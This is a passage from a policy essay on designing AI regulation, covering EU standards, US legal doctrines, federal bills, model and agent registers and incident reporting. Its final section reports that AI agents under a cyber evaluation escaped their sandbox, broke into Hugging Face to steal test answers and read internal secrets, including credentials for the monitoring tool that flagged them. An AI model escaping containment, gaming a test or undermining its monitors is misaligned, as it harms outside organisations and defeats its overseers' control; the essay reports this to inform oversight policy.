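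Certifiers couldn't watch a wall for 50 years before approving it, so they had to rely on predictions about designs with a short track record. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the episode in 2003, stressed the lack of accountability for bad predictions. The form of the code can't fully explain the leaks, because Vancouver had a similar wave of leaking apartment buildings under more prescriptive rules. Still, an official who approves an AI model because of a laboratory trial would also be relying on a prediction about something with a short track record.

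### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The EU has tried two ways of getting detailed requirements written. For high-risk systems, the AI Act contains only broad requirements, and the EU relies on private standards bodies to write the details. For instance, a company must reduce the risks of its system until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but legislators didn't specify who judges this.

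To turn such a phrase into a harmonised standard, the Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations. The national organisations nominate experts to a joint committee, which writes a draft. They then comment and vote on the draft. Finally, the Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it, which brings the presumption of compliance into effect. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the result. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated in January 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's members represented companies or consultancies.

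The standards bodies had a difficult task. The Commission made its request in May 2023, a year before legislators adopted the Act, so the experts began work while its text was still changing. They also had to cover risks to fundamental rights, which are unfamiliar to people who usually write product standards. After missing both 2025 deadlines, the two bodies agreed that October to let urgent AI drafts skip the final vote if they had done well in the earlier vote. The first harmonised standard still came 41 months after the request.

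The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, before companies would have had standards to follow. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have delayed the duties until the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates.

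Fixed dates are probably the better choice. Under the original proposal, private bodies could have delayed a public law by working slowly, and some of the experts' employers would have benefited from the delay. But if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but it would then need the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

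### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of a code of practice for them. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the four working groups and wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written *From Principles to Rules*.

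The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. They released the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties began. The whole process took less than a year.

The code is largely management-based. A developer of the most powerful models must assess severe risks, including whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept and justify that decision to the AI Office. The independent experts therefore let each company propose its own limit on bioweapon risk.

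About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. Whether a company signed made little practical difference in the first year, because the AI Office gained its powers to fine developers and order models off the market only on 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

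Critics objected most to developers' access to the chairs. The Commission invited developers to workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that this had helped large technology companies weaken the code. Some legislators who had negotiated the Act were also unhappy that the third draft moved risks such as discrimination from a compulsory list to an optional one.

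The chairs needed to hear from developers, who had most of the relevant facts and would have to apply the code. But the chairs could have asked for this information in writing and published the answers, apart from real trade secrets. Even with this flaw, the code seems a better model than the standards, because it arrived in time to be useful and the people who wrote it did not represent the companies it covers.

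### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour giving private standards a much larger role. They want these standards to be voluntary and written by open bodies in which companies, academics and civil society all take part. One such body is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's basic protocols. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Voluntary standards already govern much of the internet, mobile networks and encryption. The people who write them work with the technology and can revise them quickly. Rival standards can compete until the better one wins, and companies can adopt the same standard in every country.

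Mueller and Yoo concede that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, that industry may capture the bodies that write them, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy. They call their proposal "second-best" but argue that government regulation has serious faults too. In their view, a fair comparison is between standards bodies and regulators as they actually work, and neither should be rejected for falling short of an ideal.

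The comparison with the internet is limited because companies have a strong commercial reason to follow internet protocols. If they don't, their products can't connect to anyone else's. A developer that skips an expensive bioweapon test faces no such penalty and may reach the market sooner. Europe's late standards also count against the claim of speed, although Mueller and Yoo, who recommend a process that starts with industry and other participants, could answer that CEN and CENELEC were working to a government's order.

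A deeper objection, from Hadfield, is that private standards let industry decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers are the right people to decide how to run a trial with novices. But whether 10% more completed steps is tolerable depends on how much the public values the model's benefits and how much it fears an attack. Developers have no special authority on that question, and they have a financial interest in allowing more risk.

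A legislature could ask experts to design the trial and have a public body set the pass mark. Under Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, the government similarly sets outcomes, and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. But the trial's design affects how strict the pass mark is in practice. A trial with only ten novices in each group would usually miss a difference of 10%, so a standards body could make a strict limit ineffective by allowing small trials. The public body would therefore have to approve the design as well, and would need enough statisticians to do so.

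### How much can an American agency fill in?

In the United States, that public body would normally be an agency. The Supreme Court has made it riskier for Congress to leave gaps for federal agencies to fill, because since *Loper Bright* a court accepts an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute only if it finds the reading persuasive.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower isn't small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless it found that Congress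 had left the definition to the department. A court could likewise decide for itself which AI models count as "frontier".

Dissenting in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would now play "a commanding role" in deciding questions such as which rules constrain AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this is somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term.

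Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A plausible reading of a vague statute isn't enough. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that an existing clean air law let it push electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old product safety law would probably meet the same objection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could require approval for AI models.

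Congress can't give an agency unlimited discretion, because the nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the important policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. The Court kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, but a cautious drafter would still include some guidance for the agency.

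For the bioweapon rule, a drafter could deal with all these doctrines in a short clause:

- The agency shall define "material help" by rule, and may use training compute, test results or any other evidence of a model's capabilities.
- In doing so, it shall weigh the likelihood and severity of an attack against the model's benefits.
- It may prohibit the release of a model that exceeds the limit.

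The explicit power to define the term protects the agency under *Loper Bright*. The list of evidence matters because an agency that could only set compute thresholds might be unable to respond if a breakthrough made compute a poor guide. The factors to weigh provide the intelligible principle, and the express power to prohibit release addresses the major questions doctrine.

Drafters should also consider who is responsible for risks that a company inherits from its suppliers. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court threw out the Agriculture Department's *Salmonella* limits for processing plants because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could similarly argue that a dangerous capability came with the model. The statute could prevent that argument by stating who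 is responsible for such capabilities.

*Loper Bright* concerned how federal courts review federal agencies. State courts follow their own rules when they review state agencies, such as the new office that will write New York's rules under the RAISE Act. The main American laws on frontier models are state laws, so for now the federal doctrines have little effect on them. Those doctrines would matter much more if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one.

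## What kind of regulator should hold the powers, and over whom?

A drafter who has settled the wording of the bioweapon rule still has to decide which companies it binds and which official applies it. These decisions affect each other. Checking how hospitals use AI requires people who understand medicine, while supervising a few frontier developers requires engineers whom those developers also want to hire.

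### Models, uses or companies

A law can impose duties based on a model's features, how someone uses AI, or the kind of company that builds it. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, was model-based because it applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. New York City's hiring law is use-based because it covers software only when an employer uses it to screen people. An entity-based law would pick out companies, for example by how much they spend on AI, and have a regulator supervise their work as a whole. Financial regulators already do this with banks, checking their controls and reserves without approving every loan.

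*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this approach for the largest developers. It argues that use-based laws impose compliance costs on the many businesses that use AI, which discourages adoption and so burdens developers too. Use-based laws can also apply too late, for example if thieves steal a model's weights before any customer has used it.

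Most of their paper is about the weaknesses of model-based laws. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it did better still when it could use more computing power for each answer. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra power. OpenAI released a much smaller version too, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

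Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, after an older model has used 2 × 10^25 operations to write some of the training text. If the law counts both, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above California's threshold. If it counts only the training run, the model is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions lawmakers would have to settle: whether to count failed experiments, how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and whether a model is covered if a covered model invented a more efficient design for it. Companies could use each open question to stay just below the threshold, and a regulator could spend much of its time auditing training records without making anyone safer.

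Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The law could then cover matters that aren't tied to a particular model, such as how a company protects its secret training methods or whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

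The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research may undermine compute thresholds by reducing the compute needed to train a powerful model. The same progress would undermine a spending threshold by reducing the money needed. A start-up could also download the published weights of a strong model and cheaply train away its refusals to discuss pathogens. Its spending would be far below any plausible threshold, so an entity-based bioweapon rule wouldn't apply to it.

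Large companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball's draft federal statute defines "affiliate", and a regulator could use that definition to count related companies' spending together. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, and Illinois combines a revenue test with its compute threshold. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product has hardly any revenue, so a revenue test could miss it.

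The law should probably cover developers based on their spending, and let the regulator add a smaller developer when there is evidence that its model is dangerous, much as the European Commission can add a model to its stricter class. This power makes the law less predictable for small firms, so the statute should specify what evidence the regulator needs.

### One regulator or many?

The most centralised option is a ministry. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, along with a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A single department could gather scarce specialists in one place, and the public would know whom to blame for a failure. But many questions about AI mostly require knowledge of other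 fields. When a hospital's software misses cases of sepsis, for example, an investigator needs to know how doctors diagnose sepsis. An AI ministry would have to hire experts on medicine, lending and aviation, or depend on the agencies that already employ them.

But if everything is left to those agencies, none of them is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone build a biological weapon. They would also duplicate work, since a bank regulator and a medical regulator might each have to test the same model.

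A compromise is to keep the existing regulators and give them a central body that tests models and lends out expertise. Britain has parts of such a system: the AI Security Institute, some "central functions" that the government set up after a 2023 policy paper, and its sector regulators. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that these parts need new powers, more resources and a basis in statute before they form a coherent framework.

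New York City's hiring law showed that a regulator can have access to expertise and not use it. A statute could therefore require sector regulators to consult the central body before they close a case that depends on how a model works.

The nearest American equivalent to such a body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Statutory backing matters because a commerce secretary can reorganise or close an office that exists only by executive decision. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

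The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. If a German employer screens applicants with software built on an American company's model, a German authority deals with the employer and the software maker, and the AI Office deals with the model's developer. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

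This arrangement puts the rarest expertise in one place and keeps local regulators close to the businesses they inspect, but it depends on 27 governments doing their part. They had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about theirs, according to a European Parliament briefing. A country that has named a contact point could still have no inspectors who understand AI. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the other governments time to catch up. If they don't, a company's chance of being inspected will depend on where it operates.

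### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, the US Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are circulating the SAFE AI Act for comment as a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, but Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's revised version.

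The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except where it refers to the July version of FRONTIER. An independent verification organisation is a government-approved private body that checks developers.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The Commerce Department, with a large role for CAISI | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department; the July version created an Under Secretary for AI Security |
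| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Approval before release | No licence, but models must meet government standards | Yes, for advanced models | No |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Yes, in effect, through the licence | No |
| Emergency powers | The Commerce Secretary can order a halt | The government can block dangerous models | The government can block dangerous models; the July version also covered models in use only inside the company |
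| Start dates | Halting orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | Hashim and colleagues give no date | The July version set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules |
| Effect on state law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive; the July version blocked some new ones |

Licensing blocks a model's release until the regulator approves it, even if the regulator is slow or unsure. Suppose a bioweapon trial gives an ambiguous result and the scientists want four more months. The developer would have to wait under MONITOR's licensing scheme, but could go ahead under FRONTIER unless an official decided that the evidence justified blocking the model. Delay therefore burdens the developer under MONITOR and leaves the public exposed to the risk under FRONTIER. Licensing is easier to defend for irreversible harms, but a regulator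 with too few staff could hold back many harmless models.

FRONTIER relies mainly on management-based regulation. According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version directed the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These could oblige a developer to test for bioweapon risk, but without a binding safety standard the developer would still choose how much risk to accept. Hadfield calls this gap a democratic deficit. According to Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the duties in this version also varied with the developer's size, which is part of the entity-based approach.

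SAFE gives the government the most control. Most unusually, it would let CAISI require developers to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and then keep to them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Congress would be leaving an enormous decision to an agency, but the draft states the power expressly, which should help the power survive a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

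Government evaluators would need to be as good as the companies' own staff, and such people are expensive to hire. Relying on private organisations avoids some of the hiring, but there may be too few of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a private market for this work doesn't exist yet. It proposes that government do the checking first and gradually hand work over to approved private bodies. That seems sensible, since a government that has run the tests itself can better judge whether a private tester is competent.

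SAFE's timetable looks too slow, and the one in FRONTIER's July version too fast. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of it would start only in December 2028, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. FRONTIER's Under Secretary would have had to produce three sets of rules, each within 180 days, while receiving incident reports, registering developers and licensing private testers. Even established federal agencies often take longer than that to make rules. A post on the forum LessWrong made a related criticism in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Congress could shorten the wait by funding CAISI now, so that trained staff are in place when a statute passes.

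None of the three is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Separate Senate talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had produced no public text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the negotiators were considering a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and a power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

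### How independent can an American regulator be?

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time. This makes the regulator answerable to an elected politician, which has some value when it decides how much risk the public should bear. But a president can also more easily use such a regulator to protect a friendly company or punish a critical one.

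Another drawback is that the Commerce Department's traditional job is to promote American business, which can conflict with safety. Davies and Smakman compared British regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, using case studies by outside experts who drew on interviews, workshops and earlier research. They judged that adding goals such as innovation or competitiveness can make regulators less effective and compromise safety without much benefit to the public. Three case studies from one country can't show how often this happens, and none of the industries closely resembles AI. But the department could face a similar conflict, because it might have to promote American AI exports and block the leading exporter's new model at the same time. A statute could reduce the conflict by making safety the AI regulator's only objective, even inside the Commerce Department.

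To insulate a regulator from the president, the US Congress usually creates a commission whose members serve fixed terms, and it often lets the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 2020 it struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

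*Trump v. Slaughter* brought the 1935 precedent itself before the Court. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Lower courts ordered the FTC to let Slaughter return to work. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, and told the parties to address whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

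A new AI commission would probably resemble the FTC, since it would write rules, investigate companies and seek penalties. If the president can remove FTC members at will, the same would almost certainly be true of AI commissioners. Congress could still require several members from both parties, who would bring different views and have to argue in front of one another. But a president who disliked a decision to block a model could replace the people who made it. The three bills would be largely unaffected, because none relies on commissioners being protected from removal. A prudent drafter would design a regulator that works tolerably well even under full presidential control.

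One way to do this is to have one body assess the evidence and another make the decision. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an independent committee that recommends limits on national emissions and reports to Parliament on progress, while ministers propose the limits. An American statute could similarly require CAISI's scientists to publish their findings on a model, with real security secrets removed, before the commerce secretary decides what to do. The secretary could overrule them but would have to explain why in public. Davies and Smakman also stress outside scrutiny. In the mature systems they studied, several independent institutions hold one another to account, and academics and civil society groups criticise the regulators' methods.

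### Who pays?

A regulator funded by taxes has to compete with everything else in the budget, and New York City gave its agency no new money to enforce the hiring law. The alternative is to charge the industry, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, which has let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepts targets for how quickly it decides on new drugs, which it negotiates with the industry every five years.

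An AI regulator should avoid that bargain, because the companies know far more than the government about the product and would negotiate from a strong position. It could charge an annual levy that Congress sets and that doesn't depend on how many models the regulator reviews or approves. If the regulator cost $200 million a year and eight developers shared the bill, each would pay $25 million on average, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing power. The levy would have to be compulsory, because with so few companies paying, one that could withhold its share would have considerable influence over the regulator.

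Secure funding doesn't guarantee independence either. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that the bureau wouldn't need an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, requested no money for the next quarter. An agency's head can leave guaranteed money unspent unless the law requires particular work, such as testing every new frontier model.

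A regulator needs money mainly to hire people who understand AI models. Davies and Smakman argue that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests, because companies that design their own tests can game them. A government needs such staff to lead this work. But Davies and Smakman also found that British regulators in other fields had developed gradually, in response to growing harm, and conclude that a government can create an AI regulator early and expand its functions as evidence comes in.

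### Washington or the states?

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, or it can set a minimum and let states demand more. Its proposals have changed quickly. A June 2026 House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting by frontier developers. The Senate negotiators were still considering an override in September. But none of the three bills under discussion in December would displace stronger state laws, and SAFE's sponsors call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

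The case for one national rule is stronger for models than for uses. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so in practice it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, even though voters in other states had no say in them. States could also define the same term differently. If California counted the compute used to generate training text and Illinois didn't, the model in the earlier example would be a frontier model only in California. The federal government also has expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, much of it secret, that no state can match.

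The states already have frontier AI laws, and Congress has not passed one. State laws also protect against a weak federal regulator, which matters more if the president can fully control that regulator. State officials don't answer to the president, so a state attorney general could still bring a case that the Commerce Department preferred to ignore. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

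People on different sides of this debate would divide federal and state authority in similar ways. Ball's draft statute sets national rules for developers but lets states regulate how people use AI and keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and civil rights. ARI would also limit pre-emption to narrow federal functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and would allow it only after Congress has passed and implemented a strong law. That condition is a good one, because if a statute like SAFE pre-empted state law on the day it passed but most of its own duties started 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

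## How can a regulator see what AI developers are doing?

No government can regulate a model it doesn't know exists. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for a state's ability to know who is doing what. Early states had little legibility. Villagers shared fields under customs that outsiders couldn't understand, and many people had no surname. To collect taxes, officials drew maps that assigned each plot to a named person, and they made families adopt permanent surnames.

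Modern regulators depend on registers in much the same way. In the United States, every car has an identification number, pesticides must be registered with the Environmental Protection Agency, and makers of medical devices must register themselves and their products with the FDA. Hadfield argues that AI needs registers too, and that governments can set them up before anyone settles how dangerous the models are, because officials need the information they collect to settle that question.

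Scott also describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which officials could easily count, and how later plantings grew badly. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it collected compute figures because they are easy to count and neglected the safeguards around a model, which are harder to describe on a form.

### Why models are harder to inspect than cars or medicines

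Trade secrets make language models hard to inspect, but an inspector with complete access would still have to run experiments to find out what a model will do. A computer found the model's hundreds of billions of operations by trial and error while processing training data, and even the developer can't predict the model's behavior by reading through them. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, by contrast, investigators can trace the failure to code that a person wrote.

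Medicines are also complicated, and scientists don't always know why one works. But a tablet on sale has the same formula as the tablet tested in the trial, whereas a developer can retrain a chatbot or change its filters overnight without changing its name. A medicine also has a list of approved uses, while a general-purpose model has no such list.

### A register of models

In July 2023 Hadfield, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models. They suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments knew least about the models that would come next. They didn't claim that danger began at that size.

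A developer that wanted to deploy such a model in the country would first have to tell the registry:

- how much computation and data it used for training, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has
- what kind of data it used and where the data came from
- which tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

The developer wouldn't have to pass a test or meet a standard, but it would face penalties for a false or incomplete filing. Only the government would see the filing, as with a tax return. The registry's expert staff could compare developers. If one company reported alarming results from its biological tests and a rival with a similar model reported no such tests, the staff would know to contact the rival.

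Enforcement would rely partly on customers. Employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and banks must check that a business is properly registered before lending to it. Under the proposal, commercial buyers of AI would likewise face penalties for using an unregistered model. The government would then need to search less, and a foreign developer would have to register in order to sell to businesses in the country.

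The buyer's duty also gives the government a way to halt the use of a model. If the registry suspended a model's registration, every bank, hospital and software company that used it would have to stop using it. A buyer's software might check the model's status each time it sent a request, so that the suspension took effect quickly. Hadfield treats this as a technical question still to explore.

Suspension would work well against a model that a developer runs on its own computers and sells to businesses, but not against one whose weights have been published. It could also cause harm, for example if a hospital's software stopped in the middle of a shift, so a hospital would need a backup or advance notice.

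The power to suspend can also discourage honest reporting, because a company that finds a worrying capability would have to report it to the office that can take its product off the market. Penalties for false filings help, but they don't make a company look for problems. Requiring certain tests would help more, but it would make the register more demanding than Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly intended.

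### A register of agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Hadfield gives the example of a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do so, the agent might sign contracts to buy stock, rent a warehouse and hire people.

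Suppose an AI agent orders 10,000 kettles and nobody pays. The supplier can't send legal papers to software, and it may not know who set the agent to work. Company law solved a similar problem long ago. A business that registers in an American state must give the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers, so a supplier with a claim can look this up without tracking down the shareholders.

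Hadfield proposes that agents carry a public, lasting identification in the same way. If the law made the user or the developer liable for the agent's actions, the register would link each agent to that person or company. If the law went further and let agents own property and be sued, the register would also record their assets, and agents would need money or insurance to pay claims. As with models, anyone doing business with an agent could be required to check its registration, and the government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules. Revocation would make the agent worth much less to its owner, because nobody would be allowed to trade with it.

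Company registers also show how a register of AI agents could go wrong. Britain's Companies House made identity checks compulsory for directors only in November 2025, and until then people could form companies under invented names. An agent register would need to verify each owner's identity from the start.

The register would also work only for agents that want to do business openly. It would deal well with the unpaid kettles, but it would do little about the break-ins of 2026, because an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to show its number.

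### What governments already collect

New York has opened registration for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, ahead of the RAISE Act's start in January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Hadfield's statement that the United States had no registration specifically for AI is therefore out of date. New York's register lists companies, so it gives officials a name and a contact, but it shows them less about what each company is building than Hadfield's proposal would.

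China started earlier and requires more information. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion have had ten working days from launch to file details with the internet regulator, including the type of algorithm and their own assessment of it. Public chatbots that could have similar influence also need a security assessment. The question-bank test in China's 2024 draft standard is part of this process, which makes the process closer to licensing than to registration. China's regulator has more information than an American one, but much of the system exists to control political content.

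California has no register. It relies on published safety frameworks and on incident reports. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has been harmed. For example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

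This is a strange design for a warning system, because a government would hardly need a report to learn of an incident that killed 50 people. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act was better, since three of its four triggers required no harm.

### Can disclosure and registration work?

Neel Guha and colleagues (2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. The group included Cuéllar, one of the register's designers. They argue that a proposal may not fit the harm it is meant to prevent, or may serve one public value at the expense of another. They also question whether governments have the technical methods and staff to make these schemes work.

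The complaint about fit is partly justified. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a hospital's faulty sepsis tool would be far too small to appear on a frontier register. Hadfield answers that the register is meant to give officials the evidence they need to decide what else to regulate, not to prevent these harms directly. That is reasonable, but it means a register is worth having only if somebody uses the filings.

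The harder objection is that regulators may not be able to verify what developers report. An official who reads that a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations can't confirm the figure without the company's records, and the company can leave out tests that went badly when it lists its results. The EU's existing rules have the same problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

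Hadfield expects the registry to build this capacity, because its staff would learn from reading every developer's filings. This is partly circular, since the staff would need some expertise to learn from the filings. But a small team could start by comparing filings, which is easier than repeating the tests.

Officials would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new filing. If every minor update required one, they would receive far more filings than they could read, but if no update did, a developer could register a harmless version and then train it to do dangerous things. One workable rule would be to have developers register each family of models once and update the entry when their tests show a substantial change in capability.

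Guha and colleagues look more favourably on adverse event reporting, or incident reporting, in which people report harm to the government after it occurs, as doctors do with the side effects of medicines. Supporters and critics of registers can therefore agree on incident reporting, which had its first serious test in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, the researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

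The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including the login details for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents.

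Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

European officials appear to have learned of the incidents directly from the companies rather than from OpenAI's blog. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it before their incidents became public, as quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic's models had got into three outside organisations during tests. An August report by the legal news service JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), also says that both companies informed EU officials. The Commission official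 didn't say how much earlier the companies had done so, so it could have been weeks or hours.

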